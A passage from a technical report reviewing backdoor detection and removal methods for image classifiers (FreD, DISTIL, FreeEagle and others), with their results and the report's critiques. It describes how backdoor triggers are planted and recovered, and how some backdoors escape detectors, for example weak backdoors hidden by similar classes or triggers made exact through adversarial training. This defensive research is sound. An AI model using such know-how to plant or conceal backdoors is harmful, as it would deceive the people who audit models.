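The GAN can be trained on photographs from outside the suspect model's training set. Chen and colleagues used Chinese traffic signs for a classifier of German ones (GTSRB), a different collection of celebrity faces for a recogniser of public figures (PubFig), and a similar public dataset, STL-10, for CIFAR-10. FreD is therefore "data-free" only in the sense that it needs no samples from the training distribution. The tester still has to know roughly what the model classifies and find a large public collection of similar images. The search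 also needs white-box access, as DeepInspect's does.

The FreD paper first tested two existing kinds of GAN-based inversion. GMI, a method from 2020, produced recognisable but imperfect signs. A version that the paper calls GMI+ used a stronger generator, StyleGAN, and produced almost flawless signs. Yet repairs with the GMI+ images varied widely from run to run, and on average the trigger still worked more than ten times as often as it did after repairs with real images.

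### Two kinds of instability

Chen and colleagues then measured the triggers the search produced from each set of images. The norm in this table is the overall size of the change.

| Images | Norm of the synthesised trigger |
|---|---|
| Real | 41.4 |
| GMI | 32.2 |
| GMI+ | 35.7 |
| FreD | 39.2 |

A smaller trigger here means that the search stopped too early, even though attackers do keep their triggers small. I-BAU starts with no change to the images and builds one up until the model makes mistakes. Faint changes to real images have little effect, so the search has to continue until it finds a change as powerful as the trigger. With GMI images, a faint pattern unrelated to the backdoor is enough to change the predictions for a whole batch. The retraining then teaches the model to ignore that pattern, but the real trigger still works.

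Realism helped somewhat. The sharper GMI+ images closed a little over a third of the gap between GMI and real images, while FreD closed about three quarters of it.

The fragile proxies in the invented Neural Cleanse example had the same problem. However, Chen and colleagues measured one norm for each set of images, not one for each class. Their figures show that realistic images can be fragile, but not how often a detector would miss a backdoor as a result.

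The GMI and GMI+ images also differed from real images in the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's weights. Training normally continues until small adjustments to the weights no longer improve the predictions on the training images much, which means this gradient is close to zero. Its norm was at most 0.001 for 90% of the real images, while the GMI and GMI+ images had more varied and generally larger gradients. When I-BAU retrains the model on such images, these gradients move the weights away from their trained values, and the model loses accuracy on ordinary inputs. This should matter less to a detector such as Neural Cleanse, which searches for triggers without changing the weights.

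### How FreD makes the images more stable

FreD adds a loss for each defect. The data-perturbation loss compares the model's outputs before and after a change δ to the image:

L_dp = −cos( f(G(z)), f(G(z) + δ) )

The cosine is 1 when the two outputs point in the same direction, so minimising this loss favours images whose classification survives the change. The model-perturbation loss is the size of the gradient with respect to the weights:

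L_mp = ‖∇_θ L(f_θ(G(z)), y)‖₁

It is small for images on which the model's training has already settled.

Chen and colleagues tried each loss separately at three weights, using random noise for δ, and found that each mainly fixed the defect it was designed for. As the weight on the data-perturbation loss rose from 10 to 1,000, the trigger's remaining success rate fell from 27% to 2%, while the model's accuracy stayed between 72% and 82%. The model-perturbation loss instead brought accuracy to between 94% and 97%, but the trigger still worked on 37% to 49% of inputs.

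Random noise is a weak test of stability, because the trigger search will look for the worst change. The full method therefore searches for a harmful δ while it is still making the images. Doing this exactly would mean producing a new batch of images for every δ considered, so FreD alternates between updating the images and updating δ. It takes a trial step that makes the images more stable against the current δ, then changes δ to disrupt the model's predictions on those trial images as much as possible. Finally, it undoes the trial step and updates the images against the new δ, this time using all the losses. Chen and colleagues repeated this cycle 4,500 times for each class, on batches of 40 images.

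As printed, the algorithm starts δ at zero. The two outputs are then identical and the gradient of the cosine is zero, so the search cannot move. A working version presumably starts with a little random noise.

The combination worked better than either loss alone on a traffic-sign model with a square trigger. Compared with using GMI images alone, adding both losses raised accuracy from 87% to 94% and lowered the trigger success rate from 10% to 6%. On a face recogniser, the same change raised accuracy from 71% to 84% and lowered the trigger success rate from 26% to 3%. Adding only the data-perturbation loss lowered the face recogniser's trigger success rate further, to 1.6%, but its accuracy stayed at 71%.

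### Results on traffic signs

The main GTSRB experiment covered eight kinds of trigger. The real and synthetic sets had 20 images per class, while the set of images from elsewhere contained all the Chinese signs used to train the GAN. Each cell gives the model's accuracy after the repair, followed by the trigger's remaining success rate.

| Images used for the repair | WaNet | Blend | Average of eight triggers |
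|---|---|---|---|
| None (before the repair) | 98% / 99% | 98% / 100% | 97% / 100% |
| Real training images | 94% / 5% | 96% / 8% | 97% / 5% |
| FreD | 94% / 5% | 92% / 22% | 93% / 7% |
| GMI | 81% / 16% | 82% / 48% | 88% / 22% |
| Pixel-by-pixel inversion, as in DeepInspect | 17% / 97% | 68% / 55% | 63% / 26% |
| Chinese traffic signs | 26% / 34% | 47% / 51% | 63% / 32% |

The sets differed most on WaNet, whose trigger is a slight warping of the whole image, and on Blend, the blended-image trigger. After repair with the pixel-by-pixel images, the WaNet model misclassified most ordinary signs, and the trigger still worked 97% of the time. FreD's images worked as well as real ones.

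On traffic signs, FreD did worst against Blend, which still succeeded almost three times as often after repair with FreD's images as after repair with real ones. On the face recogniser, Blend succeeded 52% of the time after repair with FreD's images and 44% with real ones, so better proxies could have helped only a little there. On easier triggers, the choice of images sometimes hardly mattered. For example, the success rate of one nearly invisible trigger fell to 6% with both pixel-by-pixel images and real ones.

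Each result averages three runs of the removal step on the same model, so it has the same limitation as DeepInspect's ten repeats.

Chen and colleagues also compared FreD with CLP, which uses no images. CLP uses the model's weights to find channels that could greatly amplify a small change in the input, and deletes them. It matched FreD almost exactly on two of the faint triggers. On WaNet, it left the model with 1% accuracy and the backdoor working 99% of the time. Chen and colleagues explain that triggers such as WaNet and Blend change the input a lot, so the backdoor can work without the extreme amplification that CLP is designed to detect.

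In the experiment closest to detection, Neural Cleanse used the same images to reconstruct a trigger, then retrained the model to ignore it. Over six triggers on CIFAR-10, the attack's average success rate after retraining was 16% with real images, 15% with FreD's and 29% with GMI's. With pixel-by-pixel images it was 74%, so the search had mostly failed to find a useful trigger. The four sets ranked similarly with Tabor, a related trigger-inversion method. FreD's benefit is therefore not specific to I-BAU. However, these tests measured repair rather than detection and included no clean models, so they give no false positive rate.

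Chen and colleagues also used FreD's images, with mixed results, to retrain classifiers to resist adversarial examples, which are inputs with small malicious changes that cause errors even in a model without a backdoor. Under one standard attack, the traffic-sign classifier was right 23% of the time after retraining with FreD's images and 16% with real ones. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 24% with FreD's images and 42% with real ones. FreD's images had worked nearly as well as real ones for removing most CIFAR-10 backdoors, so again the same synthetic images suited one task much better than another.

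### Adding one real image per class

If a tester has a few real samples, such as one picture of each sign from a manual, FreD can use them through an additional loss that draws each synthetic image towards the real image of its class. The loss measures the distance between the two images in the model's last hidden layer, so they can look different as long as the model represents them similarly.

Chen and colleagues tested this with one trigger on each of three datasets. The table gives accuracy, then the trigger's remaining success rate. The figures for FreD alone come from their main experiments, which used 40 images per class on CIFAR-10 and 20 per class on the other two datasets.

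| Model and trigger | 1 real | 20 real | 1 real + 20 FreD | FreD alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB, faint smooth pattern | 93% / 100% | 98% / 1% | 98% / 0% | 97% / 2% |
| CIFAR-10, trigger that varies with the image | 52% / 18% | 82% / 3% | 85% / 1% | 85% / 5% |
| PubFig, watermark | 44% / 35% | 86% / 3% | 86% / 0% | 83% / 3% |

One real image per class was almost useless for removing the backdoor, which still worked every time on traffic signs. Adding 20 synthetic images gave results that matched or beat those from 20 real ones.

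The last column shows that most of the improvement came from the synthetic images. Adding a real image to them reduced the trigger's success rate by two to four percentage points and raised accuracy by at most three. These gains are uncertain because, in the main GTSRB experiment, 20 real images per class left the same smooth trigger with a success rate of 10%, compared with 1% here. Either one figure is a misprint or the results vary between runs by more than the gain from the real image.

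A single real image can be enough to find a trigger, however. Wang and colleagues' data-limited detector worked well with one per class, and *Single Image Backdoor Inversion via Robust Smoothed Classifiers* (Sun and Kolter, 2023) recovered triggers from one image in total. It changed a clean image step by step towards the target class, using a smoothed version of the backdoored classifier that is harder to fool with tiny changes, and patterns close to the true trigger appeared. Smoothing addresses fragility by making the classifier itself more stable, whereas FreD chooses more stable images. Removing a backdoor probably takes more images than finding its trigger, because retraining also has to preserve what the model has learned about each class.

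### Whether inverted images contain the trigger

Inverting a backdoored model might put the trigger into the images recovered for the target class, because the trigger makes the model very confident in that class. I-BAU would then retrain the model on images that pair the trigger with the attacker's label, which would strengthen the backdoor.

Chen and colleagues checked for this on GTSRB with four kinds of trigger. They trained a separate classifier to recognise triggers, and it made no mistakes on held-out examples. It found no triggers in FreD's 100 images per class. They then searched for generator outputs as close as possible to copies of the images with the trigger added, and the classifier still found none. Even when they put triggers into half of the GAN's training photographs, the classifier flagged only 2% of the recovered images.

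They also offer a mathematical argument that treats GAN training as a game. The discriminator is trained to score real photographs higher than generated ones, and the generator is trained to narrow the difference. At equilibrium, neither can improve its result by changing its strategy. If the generator sometimes produces images with a trigger, the discriminator can give those images the lowest score without lowering the scores of real photographs, because the clean public photographs contain no triggers. The generator would then do better by not producing them, so a generator that can produce triggers is not at equilibrium.

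The argument depends on how close to equilibrium the training has to get. Let ε be the most that either network could still gain by changing its strategy. Chen and colleagues prove that a generator capable of producing triggers can't be in an equilibrium with any ε smaller than

½ (1 − q′) · (1 / (L√2))^p · exp(−B²/2) / Γ(p/2 + 1)

Here, p is the number of random inputs to the generator, and L limits how fast the image can change with those inputs. B is the distance from zero beyond which the generator produces only nonsense. The term q′ allows for triggered images that are hard to separate from clean ones, and Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions.

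The experiments are much better evidence than the theorem. The theorem excludes triggers only if neither network could gain as much as the limit, which is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰² with 100 random inputs, L = 1, B = 10 and q′ = 0. No real training run comes close to that precision. The proof also requires triggered images to lie at least a fixed distance from every clean image, and those with a very faint trigger may not.

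*Trap-MID* (Liu and Chen, 2024) provides direct evidence that GAN-based inversion can pick up triggers. It planted backdoors in a face recogniser to protect the people in the training data. Each of 1,000 people was given a trigger that covered the whole image at 2% strength and was optimised to be hard to notice. When the model was attacked with PLG-MI, a strong inversion method, 79% of the recovered faces produced internal activations like those of triggered images, at a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of ordinary photographs. A separate recogniser matched only 6% of the recovered faces to the right person, compared with 96% for an unprotected model.

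PLG-MI's success depended heavily on the kind of trigger. When the triggers were small squares, which look out of place in a photograph, it still recovered the right person more than 90% of the time. Full-image triggers at 5% strength didn't stop it either, but at 3% its success rate fell to 2%. The discriminator penalises pictures that look unnatural, so it filters out conspicuous triggers but not faint ones.

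FreD should be safer than PLG-MI because its generator, like GMI's, learns only from public photographs. PLG-MI trains its generator against the suspect model, so the generator can learn the triggers from it. But GMI's success rate on the protected model also fell, from 14% to 0.2%. The drop suggests that the planted triggers misdirected GMI's search too, but doesn't prove that they ended up in the pictures.

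An image may also activate a backdoor without visibly containing the trigger. In *Revisiting Data-Free Knowledge Distillation with Poisoned Teachers*, Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2023) studied distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to copy the outputs of a larger "teacher". Three of them had also worked on FreD. They gave each teacher one of ten kinds of backdoor and trained the students on synthetic images or on pieces cut from a single large photograph.

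With a watermark trigger, the backdoor passed to the student almost intact. It worked on 94% of inputs when the student trained on the less realistic set of synthetic images, 99% with the more realistic set, and 100% with the photograph pieces, compared with only 11% when the student learned from clean data. Making the synthetic images more realistic therefore offered no protection.

The teacher played no part in making the photograph pieces, so they can't have contained a trigger recovered from it. Hong and colleagues suspect that unfamiliar images partly activate the same neurons as the trigger. In support, they found that with the watermark, the teacher's outputs for the photograph pieces resembled its outputs for triggered images three to four times as often as with a backdoor that didn't transfer. They found no clear pattern of this kind for the synthetic images.

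Distillation is more vulnerable to this problem than FreD because the student copies the teacher's outputs, while FreD labels each image with the class it was made for. A classifier that detects visible triggers, like the one Chen and colleagues used, wouldn't catch images that activate the backdoor in this way.

### Real photographs from elsewhere

Even real photographs can be a poor substitute for the training data if they don't cover all of the model's classes. Photographs of Chinese traffic signs did badly, leaving an average accuracy of 63% and a trigger success rate of 32%. I-BAU needs a label for every image, and Chen and colleagues used the backdoored model's own predictions as labels. Chinese and German signs don't fall into the same categories, so some of the 43 German classes had few examples or none.

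The same Chinese photographs were very useful for training the GAN. FreD used the suspect model to steer the generator towards each German class in turn, so every class had suitably labelled images.

In one test on a CIFAR-10 model, the choice of public photographs made less difference than might be expected. Chen and colleagues trained the GAN on four collections and measured how far each was from CIFAR-10 using a standard statistical distance.

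| GAN's training photographs | Distance from CIFAR-10 | Accuracy after repair | Trigger's remaining success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 itself | 324 | 87% | 1% |
| STL-10 | 3,486 | 85% | 5% |
| Caltech-256 | 3,845 | 80% | 24% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 4,068 | 89% | 2% |

The most distant collection gave almost the same result as CIFAR-10 itself. Caltech-256 was closer but did much worse, possibly because its roughly 30,000 images were too few to train a good GAN. Measured similarity to the missing data was a poor predictor of which collection would work.

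Unrelated photographs may also work better with a method that needs no labels. *Backdoor Cleansing with Unlabeled Data* (2022) describes a repair that distils the backdoored model into a student, initialising each of the student's layers so that the backdoor doesn't carry over. The repair removed six kinds of backdoor from CIFAR-10 and GTSRB models with little loss of accuracy, using unlabelled images from inside or outside the training distribution. Hong and colleagues found that distillation on unrelated images could pass a backdoor on. The two methods used different initialisation and different images, and either difference could explain why the results differ.

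Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *ARCGEN*, directly tested backdoor detection with substitute photographs from elsewhere. Their detector, ArcGen, needs only black-box access to the suspect model. The tester uses the photographs only to train a large collection of example models, half of them with backdoors. An optimiser then creates a set of query images for which the outputs of clean and backdoored models differ as much as possible, and further layers filter out differences that come only from the models' architectures. To check a suspect model, the tester runs only the query images through it and passes the outputs to the trained detector.

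ArcGen normally assumes the tester has images from the same distribution as the suspect's training data. To relax this assumption, Yang and colleagues trained the detector on models that classify ten ImageNet classes and tested it on models that classify ten different ones. The table compares the resulting AUROCs for patch triggers with those from their ordinary experiment. The first two rows are averages over the architectures in each group.

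| Suspect models | Same ten classes | Ten other classes |
|---|---|---|
| Three architectures used for the example models | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Five new architectures | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| All models pooled | 0.84 | 0.76 |

Changing the classes reduced performance only slightly when the example models included the suspect model's architecture, and about four times as much when they didn't. A tester with black-box access may not know the architecture, so the lower figures are more realistic. The pooled result matters most to someone who has to use one threshold for every model.

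The shift was also fairly mild. Both sets of classes came from ImageNet, so the photographs were similar in style, and every model had ten classes. To assess a model with a different number of classes, an ArcGen tester must train new example models and a new detector. For each of their smaller datasets, Yang and colleagues trained 1,536 example models, which took about 48 hours on eight graphics cards.

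## DISTIL: searching for triggers with a pre-trained image generator

FreD used a generator to replace the missing images and then searched for the trigger separately. DISTIL uses a generator to make the trigger itself. Anyone can download the general-purpose generator it uses, so the tester doesn't have to collect photographs similar to the training data and train a GAN on them. In the tests reported in *DISTIL* (Mirzaei, Taghavi and colleagues, 2025), the method had a higher average score than eleven other detectors. It still needs real images to decide whether a recovered pattern is a backdoor trigger, although the paper calls it data-free.

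### Triggers and adversarial noise

A search over raw pixels can find a pattern of tiny changes to thousands of pixels that looks like static but changes the model's answer. This adversarial noise works on both clean and backdoored models, so finding it is not evidence of a backdoor.

An attacker may plant a backdoor while also using adversarial training, which makes a model resist small malicious changes. Mirzaei and colleagues point out that a pixel search may then find a pattern that fools a clean model more than the backdoored one. Sun and Kolter had dealt with adversarial noise by smoothing the classifier, but Mirzaei and colleagues consider that method suitable only for patch triggers.

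A search can also find features that a clean model uses. In a simple MNIST experiment, *Universal Soldier* (2023) recovered the trigger for the backdoored class and, for each clean class, that class's distinctive features. It warns that on traffic signs or larger datasets, strong class features may produce changes about as small as a trigger. *Isolate Trigger* (2025) reports patterns from clean models that made the models assign inputs to one particular class 81% of the time on MNIST, 74% on GTSRB and 90% on PubFig. Reese and colleagues call such weaknesses "natural trojans" because the model learned them from ordinary data.

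DISTIL relies on the hypothesis that planted triggers shift the model's predictions much more than natural triggers do when added to new images. The high success rates in *Isolate Trigger* suggest that some natural triggers also work well on new images.

### How a diffusion model makes an image

A diffusion model makes images by removing noise. Training gradually adds random noise to each image until only noise is left, and a network learns to predict the added noise. To make a new image, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at each step.

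A classifier can guide this process. At each step, the program calculates which pixel changes would make a chosen class more likely, then moves the image slightly in that direction. DISTIL normally uses GLIDE, an OpenAI generator (Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues, 2021). Mirzaei and colleagues used a lightweight version trained on about 64 million images and ran it for 50 steps per image.

### One step of the search

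DISTIL uses the suspect model as the guide. For each pair of a source class and a target class, it looks for a pattern that makes the target more likely and the source less likely. At each step, it calculates

μ̃ = μ(xₜ, t) + Σ(xₜ, t) · ∇ log [ f(y_tar | xₜ) / f(y_src | xₜ) ] + λ₁ · ηₜ

Here xₜ is the partly formed image with t steps left, and μ is the slightly cleaner image that the generator would produce on average without guidance. Σ is the variance of the next image and also scales the guidance. The generator draws the next image at random from a distribution centred on μ̃ with variance Σ.

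The middle term contains the guidance. Suppose the source is "stop sign" and the target is "speed limit". The suspect model gives a half-formed image a 60% chance of being a stop sign and a 2% chance of being a speed limit, so the ratio inside the logarithm is 1 to 30. The gradient (∇) shows how to change each pixel to raise that ratio fastest. If the probabilities later reach 5% for "stop sign" and 50% for "speed limit", the ratio is 10 to 1.

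The last term adds random values between 0 and 1, scaled by λ₁. Adversarial noise usually depends on precise pixel values, so random changes should disrupt it, while a sturdy trigger should still work. However, Reese and colleagues note that attackers can use adversarial training to make a backdoor respond only to one exact pattern, and the added noise could then hide the real trigger too.

After the last step, DISTIL accepts the image as a candidate trigger if the suspect model gives the target class a probability of at least 0.95 (0.9 in the published pseudo-code). Otherwise it starts again from new noise, up to five times. Passing this threshold doesn't indicate a backdoor, since an ordinary picture of a speed-limit sign would also pass if that were the target class.

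DISTIL repeats the search for every ordered pair of classes. A classifier with 43 traffic-sign classes has 1,806 pairs, so a scan takes at least 90,300 steps. On one set of models with up to 130 classes, a scan took an average of 14.4 hours per model on one graphics card.

This generation is adaptive because the suspect model's response to each half-formed image influences the next one. A large fixed set of GLIDE images would contain a trigger only by luck. The guidance makes a trigger much more likely to appear, but calculating the gradient requires white-box access.

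A search with the generator can still produce adversarial noise. Nichol and colleagues tried guiding GLIDE with CLIP and found that the images scored well on CLIP's measure, but people preferred images made without CLIP guidance. They suspected that the guidance was finding adversarial examples for CLIP. They also explain that a guiding classifier normally needs training on noisy images. A suspect model is unlikely to have had this training. The supplement to *DISTIL* shows several patterns recovered from clean models, and they look like noise. The generator may make noise less common, but DISTIL still needs another test to separate noise from triggers.

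### Scoring the recovered pattern

That test adds the pattern δ to real images x′ of the source class and measures how far the predictions move:

score(δ) = average over x′ of [ p_tar(x′ + δ) − p_src(x′ + δ) ]

If stop signs with the pattern get a 90% probability for "speed limit" and 5% for "stop sign", the score is 0.85. If the probabilities are 10% and 70%, the score is −0.60. DISTIL takes the highest score over all class pairs and flags the model if that score exceeds a threshold.

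Using the highest score risks false alarms. A clean model with 43 classes has 1,806 chances to produce a high score by accident, compared with 90 for a model with ten classes. A threshold that works for ten classes may therefore be too low for 43.

### Results on BackdoorBench and TrojAI

Mirzaei and colleagues tested DISTIL on BackdoorBench, a public collection of backdoored models, using eleven attacks on each of three datasets. They added 100 clean models because BackdoorBench had only one per architecture. They also used six sets of image classifiers from TrojAI's competitive rounds and one set of object-detection models. The table gives average accuracy in per cent for DISTIL and six of the eleven other detectors.

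| Detector | BackdoorBench | TrojAI classifiers | TrojAI object detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| DISTIL | 88.5 | 81.5 | 63.7 |
| BTI-DBF | 81.3 | 67.6 | 52.8 |
| TRODO | 78.6 | 78.6 | 52.0 |
| MM-BD | 75.6 | 61.0 | 48.5 |
| K-Arm | 61.9 | 80.1 | 46.3 |
| Neural Cleanse | 58.8 | 63.9 | 51.1 |
| THTP | 57.2 | 62.2 | 54.3 |

The paper's abstract reports a gain of "up to 7.1%" on BackdoorBench, but this figure is the difference between DISTIL's and BTI-DBF's unrounded averages, not a maximum. In individual tests, DISTIL led the next-best detector by as much as 14 points, but at least one other detector beat it in 8 of the 33. One of the attacks it lost on was WaNet, which is unsurprising because adding one fixed pattern can't reproduce a warp. But a fixed pattern also can't reproduce a trigger that varies with the image, and DISTIL did very well against an attack that uses one.

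MM-BD is the fairest comparison for a tester with no data because it needs no clean images. DISTIL beat it by 13 points on BackdoorBench and 20 points on the TrojAI classifiers, but DISTIL had real images for scoring.

On the TrojAI classifiers, DISTIL's lead was only 1.4 points over K-Arm, a faster variant of Neural Cleanse that searches mainly the classes that look most suspicious. That lead came entirely from Round 11, where DISTIL scored 80.4% and K-Arm 61.7%. On the other five sets, K-Arm was ahead by about two points on average. Models in Round 11 had as many as four triggers, some of which worked only in a particular position, colour or texture, so DISTIL's advantage may be largest when triggers are complicated.

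It isn't clear what the TrojAI percentages measure. The main paper calls them accuracy, but the supplement lists the same numbers as AUROCs. Neither gives false positive rates. If the 88.5% on BackdoorBench is accuracy and DISTIL is equally accurate on clean and backdoored models, it would wrongly flag about one clean model in nine. That would be a serious problem for a site where nearly all models are clean.

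Teams inside the TrojAI programme did better than DISTIL. Reese and colleagues list the teams' best AUROCs from trigger inversion as 0.91 to 0.93 on Rounds 1 to 4 and 0.86 on Round 11. DISTIL scored between 0.78 and 0.85 on the same rounds, if its figures are AUROCs. But the teams had advantages. Some, for example, trained a classifier on labelled examples of clean and backdoored models to judge the recovered triggers.

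DISTIL also identified the correct target class about 73% of the time on GTSRB, compared with 65% for BTI-DBF and 42% for Neural Cleanse. In a repair test on CIFAR-10, retraining with DISTIL's triggers cut the average attack success rate from 90% to 8.6%, slightly below the 10.5% for BTI-DBF. The retraining also used 1% of the clean training data (500 images, or 50 per class), more than the 20 real images per class in most of FreD's comparisons.

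### Object detection

An object detector finds several things in a picture and draws a box around each. Mirzaei and colleagues adapted DISTIL to object detectors by adding a second gradient that pulls the predicted boxes towards a randomly chosen corner. The final score includes how far the boxes move as well as how much the labels change.

The abstract's other main figure, a gain of 9.4%, is the difference in percentage points between DISTIL's 63.7% and the 54.3% for THTP, the best of the other detectors. The gain is real but starts from a very low level, since guessing would give about 50% if half the models have backdoors. The other detectors are also weak baselines because they were all developed for image classifiers.

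ODSCAN, a detector designed for the task, did far better. Reese and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.951 in Round 10, the round that Mirzaei and colleagues used, and an average accuracy of 94% on 594 models from two object-detection rounds. ODSCAN limits the search to polygon-shaped patches near the objects and uses a few clean images. Knowing what triggers usually look like in this task seems to have helped much more than having a general image generator.

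### What the generator contributes

Mirzaei and colleagues also removed or replaced parts of DISTIL and repeated the tests on the TrojAI classifiers. The averages below cover all six rounds.

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Clean images in the search, GLIDE | 83.7 |
| Standard DISTIL | 81.5 |
| Generator trained on ImageNet | 79.7 |
| No added noise | 78.6 |
| One source class per target | 77.5 |
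| Generator trained on LSUN | 76.5 |
| Settings not tuned on example models | 75.9 |
| Clean images in the search, raw pixels | 65.9 |

The top and bottom rows give the clearest evidence that the generator helps. Both versions used clean images and added noise, but one used GLIDE and the other searched raw pixels. GLIDE raised the average score by almost 18 points, and the scores for Rounds 4 and 11 by more than 25. A search without a generator may find a simple patch, but it seems to do much worse on complicated triggers.

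The added noise contributed only about three points. Tuning the settings added almost twice as much, but Mirzaei and colleagues tuned them on TrojAI's training models, and someone testing a single unfamiliar model has no such collection. The untuned version's 75.9 is probably a better guide to what that tester can expect.

### How far DISTIL is data-free

In its standard form, DISTIL generates candidate triggers without any real images, but its scoring formula needs held-out images of every source class. The pseudo-code lists clean images as optional, which is true only for the search. Mirzaei and colleagues give no alternative way to score triggers without clean images. They mention that detectors commonly use 1% of the clean data and that they followed this practice in experiments with the baselines, but they don't say whether DISTIL's own scores used the same amount. This report therefore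 classes the complete detector as data-limited, although its search is data-free.

If clean images are available, DISTIL can use them in the search too. It then calculates the gradient on real source images combined with the half-formed pattern, not on the pattern alone. This rewards patterns that change how the model classifies real images, which is what the final score measures, and gives less advantage to patterns that merely look like the target class. Using real images in the search raised the average score by only 2.2 points, so they appear to add little to it once the generator is in place. The experiments don't show how much the scoring depends on real images, because every version used them for scoring.

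The faster version of DISTIL may need real images for another reason. For each target class, it tries only one source class, the one whose average internal activations are least similar to the target's. This cuts the scan of a Round 11 model from 14.4 hours to about 12 minutes. But calculating a class's average activations requires examples of that class, and the paper doesn't explain where they come from. The average score also fell by four points, although the paper says the shortcut doesn't sacrifice accuracy.

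A tester with no real images could try scoring patterns on synthetic ones. But with fragile images like those in the FreD experiments, many harmless patterns would score highly, even on a clean model. Stable images like the ones FreD produces might avoid this, but making them would again require a suitable GAN. Mirzaei and colleagues didn't test either option.

### Tasks outside the generator's training data

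DISTIL's generator must be able to produce the trigger, or another pattern that activates the same backdoor, but it doesn't have to draw the classes well, whereas FreD's generator must produce realistic images of every class and should not produce triggers. For DISTIL, coverage therefore means the range of patterns the generator can produce.

Tests with two replacement generators give some idea of how much the generator's training data matter. Accuracy fell by less than two points with a generator trained on about a million ImageNet pictures, and by five with one trained on LSUN, a collection that includes scenes such as bedrooms and churches. The generators also differ in design, so the training pictures may not explain the whole difference. Even so, DISTIL kept most of its accuracy with a generator whose training pictures had little to do with traffic signs. But these tests all used synthetic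 traffic signs, and the triggers were mostly coloured polygons or photo filters, which are easy for a generator to imitate.

Mirzaei and colleagues tested DISTIL on traffic signs, everyday objects and animals, and the TrojAI models, but not on medical scans or any other specialised kind of image. They also didn't test it on face recognisers, although Neural Cleanse, DeepInspect and FreD were all tested on them. Faces would be a useful test of the generator's limits, because OpenAI removed pictures of people from the training data of GLIDE's public version. Nichol and colleagues never found that version producing a recognisable person.

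For a chest X-ray classifier, the result would probably depend on the trigger. GLIDE should have little trouble drawing a white square or a printed letter in the corner of a scan. A faint change in tissue texture, or a pattern resembling a scanner fault, is much less like its training data, so the generator would tend to pull the image away from it. Small triggers could also be a problem because GLIDE's main model works at 64×64 pixels and a second model enlarges the result to 256×256. On a 1,024×1,024 scan, one pixel of the 64×64 image covers a block of 16×16 pixels, so a trigger of a few pixels could be too fine for GLIDE to draw.

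A generator trained on public scans might solve these problems, but it wouldn't supply the images for the scoring step. Real scans of a rare disease are scarce, so getting those images could be the harder problem.

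## FreeEagle and HTell: testing inner layers instead of inputs

A tester who can't get or generate realistic chest scans may not need any. A classifier turns every image into a long list of numbers before it chooses a label, and a tester with white-box access can supply those numbers directly. FreeEagle (2023) and HTell (2026) both work this way. Neither uses an image generator, so they aren't limited by which pictures or patterns a generator such as DISTIL's can draw. Their success depends on whether backdoors distort the later layers of a network, and whether the tester has other models that show how a clean one normally behaves.

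### FreeEagle: one artificial representation per class

Fu and colleagues split the suspect network in two at one of its layers. The first part, the feature extractor, turns an image into a list of numbers called a representation. The second part, the classifier part, turns the representation into a probability for each class. Fu and colleagues argue that in a backdoored model, the extractor encodes both the trigger and the ordinary contents of the image, and the classifier part gives the trigger priority. A sticker and a photo filter change an image in very different ways, but by the middle of the network each is a change in some of the representation's numbers. A test of the later layers should therefore depend less on the kind of trigger.

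The cut has to come late enough for the extractor to detect the trigger, but well before the output. Fu and colleagues recommend cutting networks of up to 30 layers near the middle, such as at the eighth layer of VGG-16, and deeper networks at roughly the tenth layer.

For each class c, an optimiser then looks for the representation r that minimises

CE(g(r), c) + λ · ‖r‖

Here g is the classifier part, and CE is the cross-entropy loss, which falls as the probability of class c rises. The second term penalises large values, with λ set to 0.005. If the cut follows a layer that replaces negative numbers with zero, as many do, the search keeps every value at zero or above, since a real image could not produce a negative one there. FreeEagle runs the search twice for each class and averages the two results. This is model inversion again, but it stops at an inner layer instead of producing a picture.

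FreeEagle next runs each artificial representation through the classifier part and records the class probabilities in a square matrix, with a row for each representation and a column for each label. The "stop sign" representation gets most of its probability on "stop sign", so FreeEagle sets the diagonal entries to zero and examines the rest. If a backdoor turns stop signs into speed limits, the classifier part has learned to let "speed limit" override the features of a stop sign, and the "stop sign" row should show a slightly higher probability for "speed limit" than for the other remaining labels. That probability can still be small, perhaps 0.01 where the others get 0.00001.

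The last step averages each column and compares the averages:

score = (max − Q3) ÷ (Q3 − Q1)

A quarter of the column averages lie below Q1, and a quarter above Q3. A high score means the other classes lean towards one label much more than the rest of the labels.

### How cats and dogs can hide a backdoor

Fu and colleagues report scores for three VGG-16 classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. A clean model scored 0.962. A model with a backdoor that made it classify birds as frogs scored higher, as expected, at 3.681. But a model with a backdoor that made it classify dogs as ships scored only 0.397, so it looked less suspicious than the clean one.

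The low score comes from classes that resemble each other. Dogs look like cats, so the "dog" representation leans towards "cat" even in a clean model, and the "cat" column already has a high average. A weak backdoor adds another fairly high column without exceeding the "cat" column. That raises Q3 but not the maximum, so the score falls. Some invented column averages for a ten-class model show the effect:

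| Model | Column averages, in order of size | Q1 | Q3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 8 | 2 | 4 | 2.0 |
| Weak backdoor | 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 7, 8 | 2.25 | 4.75 | 1.3 |
| Strong backdoor | 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 8, 20 | 2.25 | 4.75 | 6.1 |

FreeEagle therefore flags scores that are unusually low as well as unusually high. It subtracts a typical clean score, 1.0 for colour images and 1.5 for greyscale ones, and takes the absolute value. The three real models then score 0.04, 2.68 and 0.60, with the clean one lowest. However, a backdoor of intermediate strength could still score close to 1.0 before the subtraction and escape detection. The correction also requires the tester to know what clean models typically score.

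A few real images might deal with natural resemblance more directly. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) proposes an addition to existing detectors that needs a small set of clean samples. It steers the detectors' search away from a class's own features, where a trigger is less likely to be.

### How well FreeEagle works

The table shows the share of backdoored models that FreeEagle detected, at false positive rates between 1% and 5%. Fu and colleagues re-tested the noise-based detector on the same models and triggers.

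| Dataset and model | Patch | Blended image | Colour filter | Patch, some source classes only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-R, ResNet-50 | 99% | 86% | 99% | 74% |
| GTSRB, GoogLeNet | 99% | 99% | 100% | 89% |
| MNIST, seven-layer network | 97% | 81% | 79% | 78% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 98% | 73% | 85% | 71% |

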